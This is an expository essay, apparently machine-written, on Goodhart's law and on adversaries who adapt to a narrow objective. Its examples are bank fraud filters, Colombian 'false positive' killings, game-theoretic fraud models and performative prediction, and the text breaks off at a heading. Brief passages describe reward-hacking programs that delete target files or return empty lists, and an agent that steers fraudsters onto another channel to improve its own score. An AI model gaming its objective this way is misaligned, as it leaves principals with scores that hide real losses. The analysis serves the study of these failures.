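# When an agent's narrow objective provokes adversaries to adapt against the wider goal

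## The principal, the agent and the adversary

People and organisations often hand a task to someone else, or to a machine, and judge the work by a narrow measure such as targets hit, fraud blocked or clicks won. If the work goes against other people's interests, those people can change their behaviour, and the measure can keep rising while whoever set it ends up worse off. This happens in policing, war, computer security and the design of AI systems. A bank's defences against fraud are the simplest example.

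Suppose a bank installs software that checks each card payment and refuses those that look fraudulent, and the bank judges this filter by the value of card fraud it blocks. The filter works so well that stolen card numbers stop bringing in money, so some of the thieves who used them start phoning the bank's customers instead. They pose as the bank's security staff and persuade people to move their savings to a "safe" account that the thieves control. The filter doesn't check those transfers. Its score keeps rising, even though the customers may lose more in total than they did before.

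In this story the bank is the *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf another acts. The filter is the *agent*, meaning whoever or whatever the principal scores. An agent could also be a soldier, a police unit or an AI system, and the term implies nothing about its intentions. The value of card fraud blocked is the *local objective*, the narrow quantity on which the score is based. The *wider goal* is what the principal ultimately wants, here lower losses from fraud of every sort. The thieves are the *adversary*, a party that can change its behaviour and whose interests conflict at least partly with the principal's. The bank can't control the thieves, although it can rewrite its filter overnight. A shopkeeper who wants the card system to run smoothly but would like to avoid its fees is also an adversary, because the conflict need only be partial.

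The Financial Ombudsman Service's *calling time on telephone fraud* (2015) reviewed 185 British complaints about one version of the telephone scam, with losses of up to £4.3 million. The caller warned that the customer's account was in danger and often suggested ringing the bank's genuine number to check. Some landlines stayed connected for several minutes after one side hung up, so when the customer dialled the bank, the fraudster was still on the line and answered. The ombudsman thought it likely that better bank security would lead fraudsters to treat customers as the "weak link". Standard Bank, in South Africa, similarly says that fraudsters trick its clients because its controls keep them out of accounts. That explanation makes a bank's defences look good, and it is based on experience of cases rather than a controlled comparison.

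The principal also has to decide whose losses belong in the wider goal. At the time of the ombudsman's review, customers who had made the transfer themselves were unlikely to get their money back, so a bank that counted only its own losses could have seen no failure as telephone scams spread. By 2023 victims who had sent the money themselves were getting back about 62% of it, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking trade body. In October 2024 the British payments regulator went beyond an earlier voluntary code and required payment firms to reimburse many such victims, so the same scam is now a cost to the bank as well.

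### Why principals use local scores

One reason a bank doesn't ignore the filter's score and look only at total fraud losses is that its engineers need to know quickly whether last month's change to the filter helped. A refused payment is counted at once, but the victim of an investment scam may go on believing in the investment for years. UK Finance records a loss only once someone has confirmed the fraud, and it warns that many of the investment and romance scams in its 2025 figures probably began some time before.

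Refused payments are also easy to count, while telephone fraud is much harder to count because agencies define it differently and, as the Financial Ombudsman Service noted, some victims are too ashamed to report it.

Credit and blame are also easier to assign for the filter's block rate than for total fraud losses. If the filter blocks a larger share of fraudulent payments after its engineers retrain it, their work probably contributed. Total losses also depend on social media companies, telephone networks, the police and the customers' own caution. According to UK Finance, 66% of the cases in which victims sent the money themselves began online and another 17% began through telecommunications, both outside the bank. It would be unfair to promote or dismiss the card-filter team based on total losses, and that figure responds too little to changes in the software to be used for tuning it.

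So a local score is often a sensible choice, and it may track the wider goal for years. As long as most thieves find cards the easiest target, a bank that blocks card fraud lowers its total losses. But this link between score and goal depends on what the thieves choose to do, and the filter changes their incentives.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the difficulty comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they looked for a measure of the money supply that had moved in step with national income, and hence with prices, and tried to steer that. Britain changed its system of monetary management in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes the experience of running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 the old relationships had broken down in many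 countries.

Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, drew the general lesson at a conference in Sydney that year: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." This is the original form of Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his account of its origin, he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation.

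The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could have loosened any of these relationships, but the breakdown still seemed worst for the measure each country had picked as its target. Chance may explain some of this. A measure picked for its steady record probably owes part of that record to luck, and should be expected to become less steady even if nobody reacts. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) lists this as one of four mechanisms behind the law; another is the actions of a party with different goals. Goodhart's own explanation is mainly about behaviour. A change in the method of control gives the people under control a reason to act differently. He adds that authorities who have announced a target have a reason to show success, and may overlook signs that someone is manipulating the result. A fraud department with a rising score has much the same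 reason to overlook the first reports of telephone scams.

The popular form of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the growth of auditing in British universities. The two forms emphasize different things, though people tend to treat them as interchangeable. The popular form suggests that the measure itself becomes inaccurate, as it would if a university learned to look good to its auditors without teaching any better. In the bank's case the measure can stay accurate, because the filter really did block that much card fraud. The original wording fits this case better because what broke down was the regularity that once connected blocked card fraud to lower total losses.

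Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, makes the related point that the regularities may be genuine but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A bank could find in ten years of honest records that total losses fell whenever card fraud fell, and still go wrong by relying on that pattern, because all the records predate the filter. Goodhart's law does not make this error certain, since Goodhart wrote "tend to". How far a relationship weakens depends on what the other side can do and what it would gain by doing it.

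### How adversaries respond

In game theory, a party's *best response* is the action that serves it best, given what the other party does. Suppose a thief can either use stolen card numbers or run telephone scams. Card numbers are less trouble, so using them is the thief's best response as long as the bank lets most payments through. Once the bank's filter refuses most of those payments, telephone scams may become the best response, even though they are no easier or more lucrative than before.

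Thieves can appear to adapt strategically even if none of them planned it. Those who keep using blocked cards earn little and gradually give up, while a few who happen to try telephone fraud do well and others copy them. The shift can take time because a new kind of fraud requires new skills and accomplices, and thieves may misjudge what will pay.

The adversary's best response may also be to give up. If telephone fraud pays too little to be worth the effort, the filter makes some thieves quit, and total losses fall by roughly as much as the score indicates. The outcome depends on how good the adversary's next-best option is and how much that option harms the principal.

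The bank can respond by putting more effort into stopping suspicious transfers, and then the thieves' choice changes again. Something like this seems to have happened in Britain. *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund*, published in 2026 by the consumer group Which?, reports that fraudsters increasingly persuade victims to approve card payments, after years in which security efforts had concentrated on bank transfers. Jonathan Frost of BioCatch, a fraud-detection company, compares fraud in Britain to a balloon that expands somewhere else when squeezed. The comparison assumes that the total amount of fraud stays the same, which need not be true.

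*Adaptation* is any change in the adversary's behaviour or numbers that the agent's policy causes. It comes in three kinds. Displacement is a move to another place, time, method or victim, like the card thief's move to the telephone. Evasion is learning how the defence works and getting past it while continuing the same activity. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) describes criminals who responded to two-factor authentication, a second check on the user's identity, by manipulating victims into revealing their one-time passcodes. Backlash occurs when the agent's actions bring the adversary new recruits, support or resolve. For example, a raid may kill a bystander, whose brothers then join the other side.

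A telephone call to a customer can be evasion or displacement. It is evasion if the caller wants a passcode in order to use a stolen card, because the card fraud is continuing. It is displacement if the caller wants the customer to send a bank transfer, because the thief has changed method. Successful evasion leaves a loss on a card account, where a bank that tracks card losses as well as blocked payments will find it, but displaced fraud no longer appears in the card figures. Backlash can even raise the score, because a larger enemy offers more targets to hit.

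### Two questions for every case

An agent's own records usually show how its score changed. It is much harder to tell what happened to the wider goal after the adversary responded, as the British fraud figures for 2025 illustrate.

According to UK Finance, the industry prevented £1.33 billion of card fraud that year, up 12%. Card losses barely changed, at £594.9 million. Losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which victims send the money themselves, rose by 19% to £576.4 million, accounting for all of the 4% rise in total losses, to £1.28 billion. On its face, this is the bank's case on a national scale, with the score improving while the wider goal moved further away.

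The details don't fit that story well. If thieves had been abandoning cards, attempted card fraud should have fallen, but its value, counting both prevented and successful fraud, rose 8%, from about £1.78 billion in 2024 to £1.93 billion in 2025. The filters stopped roughly 69% of that value, up from 67% the year before, but much of the gain in the score came from there being more fraud to stop. The number of successful card frauds also rose, by 11%, though the average loss fell. UK Finance attributes the lower average partly to one-time passcodes. Criminals get round these by deceiving the cardholder, which is evasion rather than displacement.

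The growth was not in telephone fraud either. Losses to callers posing as the police or a bank were the lowest since 2020, while investment scams, which fraudsters often promote through social media, rose by 40%. Telecommunications' share of the value of authorised fraud fell from 45% in 2022 to 28% in 2025, but the share with no known origin rose from 4% to 24% and could include some telephone cases.

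None of this rules out displacement. Some people now running investment scams might have stayed with card fraud if the filters had been weaker, and total losses might have been far higher without the filters. National totals for two years cannot separate these possibilities because they include no comparison group of customers without the filters. A stronger test would follow banks that tightened their card controls at different dates and check whether scam losses rose first among customers of the banks that tightened first.

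## How this failure differs from cheating on the score and from ordinary drift

Suppose a bank's fraud filter scores better every year while the bank's customers lose more money. The filter may have driven thieves to switch to telephone scams. But staff could also be labelling honest payments as fraud to improve their figures, or telephone scams could be spreading for reasons unrelated to the filter. The bank needs to know which problem it has, because an audit would catch the mislabelling but would not stop the thieves.

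The failure that comes from an adversary's response has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. The agent improves the local objective itself, and not merely the record of it.
2. The adversary changes its behaviour or its numbers because of the agent's policy.
3. That change harms the wider goal.
4. The agent's score does not register the harm.

This failure requires a real improvement, so cheating on the score doesn't count. If staff relabel honest payments as fraud, the recorded value of blocked fraud rises, but the filter has blocked no more fraud than before.

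This failure requires adversaries to respond to the agent's policy, which distinguishes it from both drift and ordinary side effects. A filter that refuses too many honest payments leaves customers unable to pay, but that harm doesn't depend on thieves doing anything new.

The harm done by adaptation has to be measured against a baseline. Suppose thieves steal £10 million a year with stolen cards, and a new filter would cut this to £2 million if they carried on as before. Some of them switch to telephone scams instead, and total losses come to £5 million. The switch has cost customers £3 million, although they are still better off than without the filter. If total losses had come to £12 million, they would have been better off without it. Both outcomes meet the definition, but only the £12 million loss gives the bank a reason to turn the filter off. Thieves who respond to the filter by giving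 up have also adapted, but their adaptation does no harm.

The last condition matters because the principal can notice the problem if the score falls when the adversary adapts. If thieves learn to disguise their payments and the filter then blocks less fraud, its engineers can see that something is wrong. Some scores reflect the harm only after months or years, and until then the principal has no more warning from the score than if it never reflected the harm.

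AI researchers use the term *reward hacking* when a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) takes some early examples from a list by the researcher Victoria Krakovna. One program deleted the file that contained the target output. Another, which had to produce a sorted list, returned an empty one. Deleting the file is cheating, but an empty list counts as sorted, so the second program met its local objective as written. It differs from the bank's case because nobody responded to what the program did. A programmer could find the fault by watching the program run alone, whereas the bank could test its filter on last year's payments and find nothing wrong.

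### The four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimization collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Most of their four variants don't require an opponent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, uses basketball examples in its 2018 summary, *New paper*.

In the *regressional* variant, the score M equals the true goal G plus random error. Choosing the cases with the highest M therefore selects for errors that raise M as well as for high G, and this happens with any inexact measure. For example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player who is 6 feet 3.

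The *extremal* variant arises because a relationship that holds in the ordinary range may fail at the extremes. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

In the *causal* variant, the principal's own action changes the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses measured wind speeds to decide where to place windmills. If the planner builds enough of them, they slow the wind and the old measurements no longer apply.

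In the *adversarial* variant, somebody with different goals causes the collapse, as when aspiring players lie about their height. The bank's telephone thieves are another example. But lying about one's height is cheating on the score, so the variant includes more than the failure that the four conditions define.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial variant into two. In one part, which they link to Campbell's law, a close relative of Goodhart's law, a party knows the principal's measure and exploits its errors. Suppose a bank gives each payment a trust score M = G + X, where G is how genuine the payment is and X is the error. Thieves look for payments where the size of the theft times X is large. Their biggest thefts then go through accounts that look safer than they are, such as ones with long, clean histories. When the bank approves the payments with the highest trust scores, it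 approves many of the thefts. If the errors average zero, the thieves' criterion is uncorrelated with the size of the theft across all payments, and the correlation appears only among the payments the bank approves.

In the cobra effect, British officials in India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The breeders both caused the damage and earned the reward, so they correspond to the agent rather than to an outside adversary. Manheim and Garrabrant obscure this difference by using "agent" both for someone the principal pays by the score and for an outsider who exploits the score.

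*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online response to an earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is much broader than the other variants and needs subdividing. Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had said plainly that the adversarial case was less clear than the others and needed more work. He added that he had left failures among several agents out of a later essay because they were hard and he did not understand well enough how they worked.

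### Failures among several agents

Manheim's 2019 paper is an attempt at that further work. It lists five ways an agent can do badly because of what others do, whether or not anyone means harm.

Accidental steering happens when several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not expect. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Some displacement also fits this description. A thief who takes up telephone fraud because other thieves are profiting from it may never have heard of the bank's filter, and isn't exploiting any flaw in it.

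In a coordination failure, agents with compatible goals clash. For example, scientists who compete for a fixed pool of grants may put so much work into applications that they do less research. Coordination failure falls outside the definition because nobody gains from defeating anyone else's goal.

The closest match is adversarial misalignment, in which an opponent understands the agent well enough to pick situations the agent handles badly, much as a chess program can choose the openings its opponent plays worst. In one of Manheim's models, the victim wants a quantity x to be high but sees only a noisy reading of it. The opponent wants x to be low and can see how noisy each reading is. The opponent steers the victim towards the noisiest cases, so the victim chooses readings that are high only because of noise.

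Manheim's real-world example comes from electricity markets, where software sets production and prices by known rules. The owner of a power station can time its maintenance so that the software sets a price that favours the owner, as Enron legally did. If the operator judges the software by whether it finds the cheapest schedule among the available stations, the software can score perfectly while customers pay more. This mode describes evasion well, and also displacement when the adversary chooses its new target by studying the defence.

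Input spoofing means feeding the agent false evidence, as traders do when they post orders they intend to cancel. Input filtering means hiding true evidence from the agent, as traders do when they trade privately. Only some of these cases meet the definition, depending on whether the false evidence also makes the score false.

Goal co-option is sabotage in which the opponent gets into the system the agent runs on and changes the agent's reward function, data or output. For example, a thief might break into the bank and rewrite the filter's rules. The filter would then no longer be improving the objective the bank had set.

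Backlash doesn't fit naturally into any of Manheim's five failure modes. Each of his models starts with a fixed set of agents, but a raid that brings the enemy new recruits adds more agents.

### Colombia's "false positives"

Soldiers in Colombia murdered civilians and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. They often lured the victims to remote places and planted weapons on the bodies. Colombians call these killings "false positives". El Espectador's *JEP eleva a 7.961 las víctimas de falsos positivos* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the country's peace court raised its count of the victims between 1990 and 2016 to 7,961. The court's figure in 2021 was 6,402, according to El País' *JEP advierte que habría 21.000 casos adicionales de falsos positivos* (2026), and it has warned that there may be 21,000 more cases with unidentified victims.

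The killings rose sharply after Álvaro Uribe became president in 2002 and stepped up the war against left-wing guerrillas. Soldiers could earn holidays, medals and promotion for combat kills. A secret 2005 army directive also offered money, with no limit on the number of rewards for killing low-ranking fighters. The money was meant for informants, but soldiers received some of it. One soldier told a United Nations investigator that a kill earned his unit 15 days off, and that soldiers tried to "earn" time off before important holidays.

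Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, model an officer who can put effort into fighting guerrillas or into faking kills. The army rewards a reported total, q_T + αq_F. Here q_T measures real rebels killed, q_F measures civilians killed, and α, between 0 and 1, is how easily a murdered civilian passes for a guerrilla. Weak courts raise α. If neither kind of effort affects the cost of the other, the officer's best choice of effort on faking is

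a_F = πsα / c_F

where π is how much the officer cares about the reward, s is the strength of the reward and c_F is the cost of faking. Stronger rewards therefore lead to more murders, particularly under ambitious officers and where courts are weak. Weak courts have no such clear effect on the number of real rebels killed. This difference helps to distinguish deliberate murder from accidental deaths in heavier fighting.

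To test the model, Acemoglu and colleagues compared 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010. The army had grown so fast that colonels had to lead brigades that generals would once have led. Colonels had more to gain from a high count, because promotion to general is the hardest step in a Colombian officer's career. The researchers measured the weakness of local courts by the share of complaints against public servants that concerned judicial officials in the years before the rewards began.

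False-positive incidents rose from 0.010 per municipality per year before 2003 to 0.132 between 2003 and 2008, then fell to 0.007. Incidents in which troops killed real rebels rose only from 0.41 to 0.44 when the rewards came in. The increase in false positives was larger where colonels commanded more of the brigades and where courts were weaker, but weak courts had no significant link with real rebel deaths. The researchers estimate that putting generals in charge everywhere would have prevented about 7% of the false-positive incidents, and bringing all courts up to the best level about 10%. They think the rewards themselves may explain much more of the national rise. They don't present the estimates as causal, because other things were changing at the same time. Their data, from a Jesuit research centre, include only 1,513 victims between 1988 and 2011, far fewer than the court has counted.

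The evidence that security got worse became weaker between versions of the study. *The Perils of Top-down State Building* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2016) found that guerrilla and paramilitary attacks became more frequent in municipalities with more colonels, and a summary for general readers, *How not to build a state* (2016), repeated this. The 2020 version found only "no discernible improvement". It estimated that having colonels in charge raised the chance of a guerrilla attack by about one percentage point in the years of the rewards, with a margin of error of nearly five points either way. Security may have declined, but these figures don't establish that it did.

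The Colombian case doesn't fit the definition because the soldiers raised the number of guerrillas reported killed, not the number actually killed. American units in Vietnam did the same when they inflated their body counts. The Colombian guerrillas did change their behaviour in one respect, by withdrawing to more remote areas, which partly explains why real rebel deaths fell during the period. An accurate count would have shown that fall, but the defence ministry's figures showed a rise.

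The remedy for cheating is to check the records. When a general took over one of the brigades from a colonel, he investigated its unusually high number of kills and dismissed an officer who later confessed to 57 false positives. The brigade's reported killings fell from 181 to 60 a year. A similar investigation of the bank's filter wouldn't stop the telephone scams, because it would find that every payment the filter had blocked was fraudulent.

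Cheating can also provoke an adversary. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest, while calling the idea a little speculative, that the murders destroyed trust in the army and so may have made security worse. If that distrust led people to join the guerrillas, Colombia suffered backlash as well as cheating, and honest records alone would not have undone the backlash.

### Bacteria and decoys

Antibiotic resistance is a harder case because bacteria have no intentions. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria, while any resistant ones survive and multiply. If a hospital judges its doctors by how many patients recover each month, they may improve their score by curing more patients while resistant strains spread to other hospitals, where the drug later fails. This meets all four conditions if an adversary's "interests" can include whatever helps it survive and spread. That seems reasonable, since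 thieves can also adapt without a plan.

Intention still affects when adaptation begins. Thieves who hear that a bank is about to install a filter can change their methods in advance, but a population of bacteria shifts only once the drug is in use. A principal who looks for adaptation only after the filter is installed could therefore miss changes the thieves had already made.

Decoys are hard to classify for another reason. An air force might judge a targeting system by the number of missile launchers it destroys, and the enemy might respond by putting out inflatable ones. The system hits them, the recorded total rises and the real launchers survive. The enemy has adapted and the air force is worse off, but the system has not destroyed more launchers. The record is false, as it was in Colombia, though here the adversary falsified it, and better photographs of the wreckage would correct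 the score.

If the air force instead counts approved targets struck, the rise is real and the case meets the definition. A case without fakes can also meet it. Thieves could keep a bank's investigators busy by sending thousands of payments on stolen cards, expecting the filter to refuse them, while they carry out the real theft by telephone. Each refused payment would be a true case of blocked fraud, so checking the records more carefully would not reveal the problem.

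### Drift that would have happened anyway

Drift is change that does not depend on the agent's policy. As more people bank by phone, transfers and transfer scams may both grow, whatever a bank does about cards. Thieves may also be reacting to something other than the bank's policy, such as a police operation against card gangs. To tell adaptation from drift, the principal has to estimate what the adversary would have done without the policy.

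The Colombian study concerns a change in soldiers rather than in an adversary, but its checks would work for either. Acemoglu and colleagues first looked at 2002, the year before the rewards began by their dating, and found no sign that false positives were already rising faster in places with more colonels or weaker courts. They then allowed for a separate steady trend in each municipality. The result for weak courts hardly changed, but the estimates for colonels shrank by about 30% to 50% and remained statistically significant only if the rewards were assumed to grow stronger each year.

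After the rewards stopped in 2008, the differences between municipalities disappeared, even though colonels' average share of brigade commands had risen from 22% to 44%. If colonels had just been worse at controlling their troops, the killings should have continued. A steady drift would not have stopped at that moment either. But the scandal that ended the rewards also brought public scrutiny and dismissals, so the reversal doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

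The results of these checks can depend on how researchers set them up. Without the controls for local characteristics such as poverty and earlier violence, the estimate for colonels was usually smaller and not statistically significant, and there were some signs that the municipalities had already been following different trends.

Researchers who compare banks that tighten their card controls at different dates could also track scam losses among a bank's customers when it relaxes its controls. If those losses fall back, adaptation is a more likely explanation than drift.

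Displacement can spoil such a comparison. Thieves who give up on cards may telephone anyone whose number they can find, including customers of banks that have not changed their controls. Losses would then rise at all the banks together and look like drift, although the tighter controls had caused the rise. Acemoglu and colleagues faced a similar problem, because guerrillas could have moved away from the brigades with the strongest rewards. They checked whether incentives in neighbouring municipalities affected local killings and found no significant effect. A bank could compare whole regions, so that thieves who work locally would be less likely to reach the comparison group. This would not help with callers who work nationwide, so the bank would also need evidence from the thieves themselves, such as seized messages that show when and why they changed methods.

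## A worked model of how a better score can raise total losses

An example with invented figures makes it possible to work out exactly when a stricter card filter does more harm than good.

The example is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side, the leader, commits to an action, and the other side, the follower, observes it and chooses its best response. Here the bank leads by setting its filter, and the fraudsters follow.

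Suppose the fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a month. An attempt with a stolen card takes £100 if the filter doesn't block it, and costs them nothing. A telephone scam takes £200 but succeeds only 40% of the time, so it takes an average of £80 per call. Each call costs the fraudsters £50 in effort, which leaves them £30. The bank can set its filter to block 60%, 70% or 90% of card fraud. Stricter settings refuse more genuine payments, which costs the bank £0, £1,000 and £5,000 a month respectively. If both methods pay the same, the fraudsters stay with cards.

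| Card fraud blocked | Fraudsters' average gain per card attempt | Method they choose | Loss if they had stayed with cards | Loss on the card channel after they respond | Total loss after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £40 | Cards | £40,000 | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| 70% | £30 | Cards | £31,000 | £31,000 | £31,000 |
| 90% | £10 | Telephone | £15,000 | £5,000 | £85,000 |

Losses in the table include the cost of refused payments. At 90%, a card attempt earns less than the £30 from a call, so all 1,000 attempts move to the telephone. The strictest filter therefore more than doubles the total loss, because customers lose £80,000 and refused payments cost another £5,000.

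The rule about ties matters less than it may seem. Models of this kind usually assume that an indifferent follower does what suits the leader. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that this assumption only makes the best solution well defined, because the leader can generally remove the tie by adjusting its choice slightly. If the bank could block 69% of card fraud, the fraudsters would earn £31 from a card attempt and clearly prefer it, and the bank's losses would rise by less than £1,000.

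### Which agents pick the harmful setting

An agent that tests each setting on last month's data will pick 90%. All of last month's attempts used cards, so the agent predicts £10,000 of fraud and £5,000 of refused payments, the lowest total of any setting. Adding telephone losses to its score would not change the choice, because there were none last month.

Foresight alone doesn't help either. If an agent predicts the fraudsters' response correctly but the bank scores it only on the card channel, the agent compares £40,000, £31,000 and £5,000 and again picks 90%. Foresight makes this harmful setting look £10,000 better, because every fraudster who switches to the telephone counts as card fraud prevented.

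Only an agent that predicts the response and answers for losses on both channels picks 70%.

Banks retrain their filters regularly, but in this model retraining doesn't correct the mistake. After a month at 90%, the new data consist entirely of telephone scams, which the card filter cannot stop. All three settings would have let through the same £80,000, so retraining selects the cheapest, 60%. The fraudsters then go back to cards, and the next retraining selects 90% again. Losses alternate between £85,000 and £40,000 and average £62,500 a month, twice the cost of staying at 70%. The same cycle occurs if retraining counts only card losses.

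If the fraudsters take a month to respond, the cycle lasts four months and losses average £55,000 a month. In the first month, before anyone has switched, losses are £15,000 and the new filter looks like a great success.

Staying at 70% takes some discipline because, while the fraudsters are using cards, each month's data suggest that moving to 90% would cut losses from £31,000 to £15,000. Commitment is valuable because it rules out that move. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives a small game in which a player who cannot commit gets a payoff of 1. By committing to an action that would be the worse choice whatever the other player did, the same player gets 2, because the other player's best response changes. Announcing the action without committing to it would not work, since the player would gain by going back on it and the opponent knows that.

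A leader can also commit to a random mixture. Suppose the bank has no 70% setting, but can apply the 90% filter to a random third of payments and the 60% filter to the rest. Fraudsters who can't tell which filter they will meet face an average block rate of 70% and stay with cards, so the total loss is £31,667. Monthly retraining uses the same two settings but costs about twice as much, because the fraudsters know which one is running. Conitzer likewise explains that randomizing helps only if the follower must respond before learning the result of the draw.

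The bank also needs to know its opponents well. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the leader has to know what the follower wants, while the follower only has to observe the leader's strategy, and that in practice the leader's knowledge is inexact. If telephone scams succeed 41% of the time instead of the estimated 40%, a call earns £32, all the fraudsters switch to the telephone under the 70% filter, and the total loss is £83,000. The 60% filter would keep them on cards up to a success rate of 45%. If the bank's estimate is right, the 60% filter costs £9,000 more than the 70% filter, which may be a reasonable price for that margin of error.

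### When a stronger defence cannot hurt

The harm in this example depends on the fraudsters keeping less than their victims lose. To see why, let U(d, a) be the adversary's net gain from attack a against defence d, and let L(d, a) be the principal's loss. Suppose that L and U are always equal, so that whatever one side loses the other gains. Game theorists call this a *zero-sum* game. Now replace d with a defence d′ that is stronger everywhere, meaning that no attack earns more against d′ than it did against d. If a was the adversary's best response to d, and a′ is its best response to d′, then

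L(d′, a′) = U(d′, a′) ≤ U(d, a′) ≤ U(d, a) = L(d, a)

The first inequality holds because d′ is stronger than d, so a′ does no more damage against d′ than it would against d. The second holds because a was the best attack available against d, and a′ was among the options. The new defence therefore cannot raise the principal's loss.

Planning is also simpler in a zero-sum game. Conitzer notes that the best strategy to commit to is then the one that guards against the worst possible attack, and that the same strategy is right when neither side observes the other. A bank in such a game could prepare for the most damaging attack without separately working out what the fraudsters prefer.

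If the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, there is a gap between what the principal loses and what the adversary gains, and

change in loss = change in the adversary's gain + change in the gap

A stronger defence can't increase the gain of an adversary that was already making as much as it could. So total losses rise only if the gap between losses and the adversary's gain grows by more than the gain shrinks. In the example, card fraud has no gap, but each telephone scam has a gap of £50, since customers lose £80 and the fraudsters keep £30. Moving the filter from 60% to 90% cuts the fraudsters' gain from £40 to £30 per attempt and raises the gap from zero to £50. Losses therefore rise by £40 per attempt, or £40,000 a month. The refused payments, which benefit no fraudster, add the other £5,000.

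Attackers and defenders often value the same attack differently. The risk analyst Vicki Bier, cited by Korzhyk and colleagues, observed that terrorists care about the cost of mounting an attack and its propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. In fraud, the victim's distress is a loss from which the thief gains nothing.

A gap can make it sensible to refuse a free improvement. Even if the 90% filter refused no genuine payments, the bank would lose £80,000 with it, compared with only £31,000 at 70%. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) reach a similar conclusion using a model where a defender spreads resources over several locations and an attacker picks one. The defender sometimes prefers to leave a site more vulnerable even when lowering the risk would cost nothing. In a companion paper, also titled *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2007) explains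 that putting more resources into one location makes an attack on the others more likely.

A better filter can raise losses even in a zero-sum game if the adversary has not yet found its best option. Suppose calls took no effort, so fraudsters kept the whole £80. Well-informed fraudsters would already be telephoning, but these have never tried it. A 90% filter makes them look for another method, they discover the telephone, and losses rise from £40,000 to £85,000. A bank that assumes its opponents have already found their best option would miss this danger.

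The argument also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If attempts grew by more than 30%, the stronger filter would do net harm. At 70%, each attempt costs customers £30, so 1,300 attempts would cost £39,000. Adding the £1,000 of refused payments gives £40,000, which is what the bank lost at 60%. Lower earnings give nobody a reason to take up card fraud, so the growth would need another cause, as when raids bring an insurgency new recruits.

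### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies similar games between people and the software that judges them. In one example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well, so it decides to use the number of books in admissions. Parents can respond by filling an attic with unread books.

In their model, a player called Jury publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people. A player called Contestant, who starts with features x, can change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant makes the change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. An indifferent Contestant stays put, like the fraudsters at 70%. Jury wants to maximize

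Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

where h(x) is the correct decision and Δ(x) is what the person presents after responding to the rule. In other words, Jury wants to judge people correctly by their original features.

For instance, if each book costs 0.04 on this scale, a family will buy at most 49 books to get a child in. A school that wants the families who started with at least 100 books should therefore require 149. A family that started with 99 would need 50 more, at a cost of exactly 2, and won't buy them. The school then makes no mistakes, but a family that started with 120 books has to buy 29 more to get a place it already deserved.

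Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn nearly optimal rules when the cost depends separately on where a person starts and where they end up, as it does with books. For general costs, they proved that no efficient method can even come close to the best rule unless P equals NP. They tested their approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the assumed costs were substantially wrong.

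This method gives an agent foresight, but it doesn't determine what the score should cover. Contestant can change its features but cannot leave the population that Jury judges, whereas a thief can leave it by switching from card fraud to telephone scams. The bank itself would have to include those scams in the model.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to any model whose use changes the data it is used on, whether or not anyone is trying to game it. For example, a forecast that a road will be empty can draw so many drivers that the road fills up.

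The central concept is the *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from using a model with setting θ. For the bank, D(60%) and D(70%) consist entirely of card attempts, and D(90%) consists entirely of calls. The *performative risk* of a setting is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a single case and ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss on that case. Over 1,000 attempts, the three settings' performative risks give the same total losses as before, £40,000, £31,000 and £85,000.

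A setting is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, so the bank's optimum is 70%. Perdomo and colleagues show that in strategic classification the performative optimum is the leader's best choice in the Stackelberg game. A setting is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other on the data it produces, so that retraining on those data returns the same setting. The bank has no stable setting, because 60% and 70% produce card data, on which 90% does best, and 90% produces telephone data, on which 60% does best.

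Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, separates two ways of lowering performative risk. *Learning* means doing better on the data as they are, and *steering* means shifting the data in a favourable direction. When the bank goes from 60% to 90%, learning appears to cut its losses from £40,000 to £15,000, but the shift in the data then adds £70,000. On a score that covers only cards, the same shift lowers losses by another £10,000. An agent that foresaw the shift and was scored only on cards would therefore steer fraudsters towards the telephone by minimizing its own performative risk.

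### When retraining settles down

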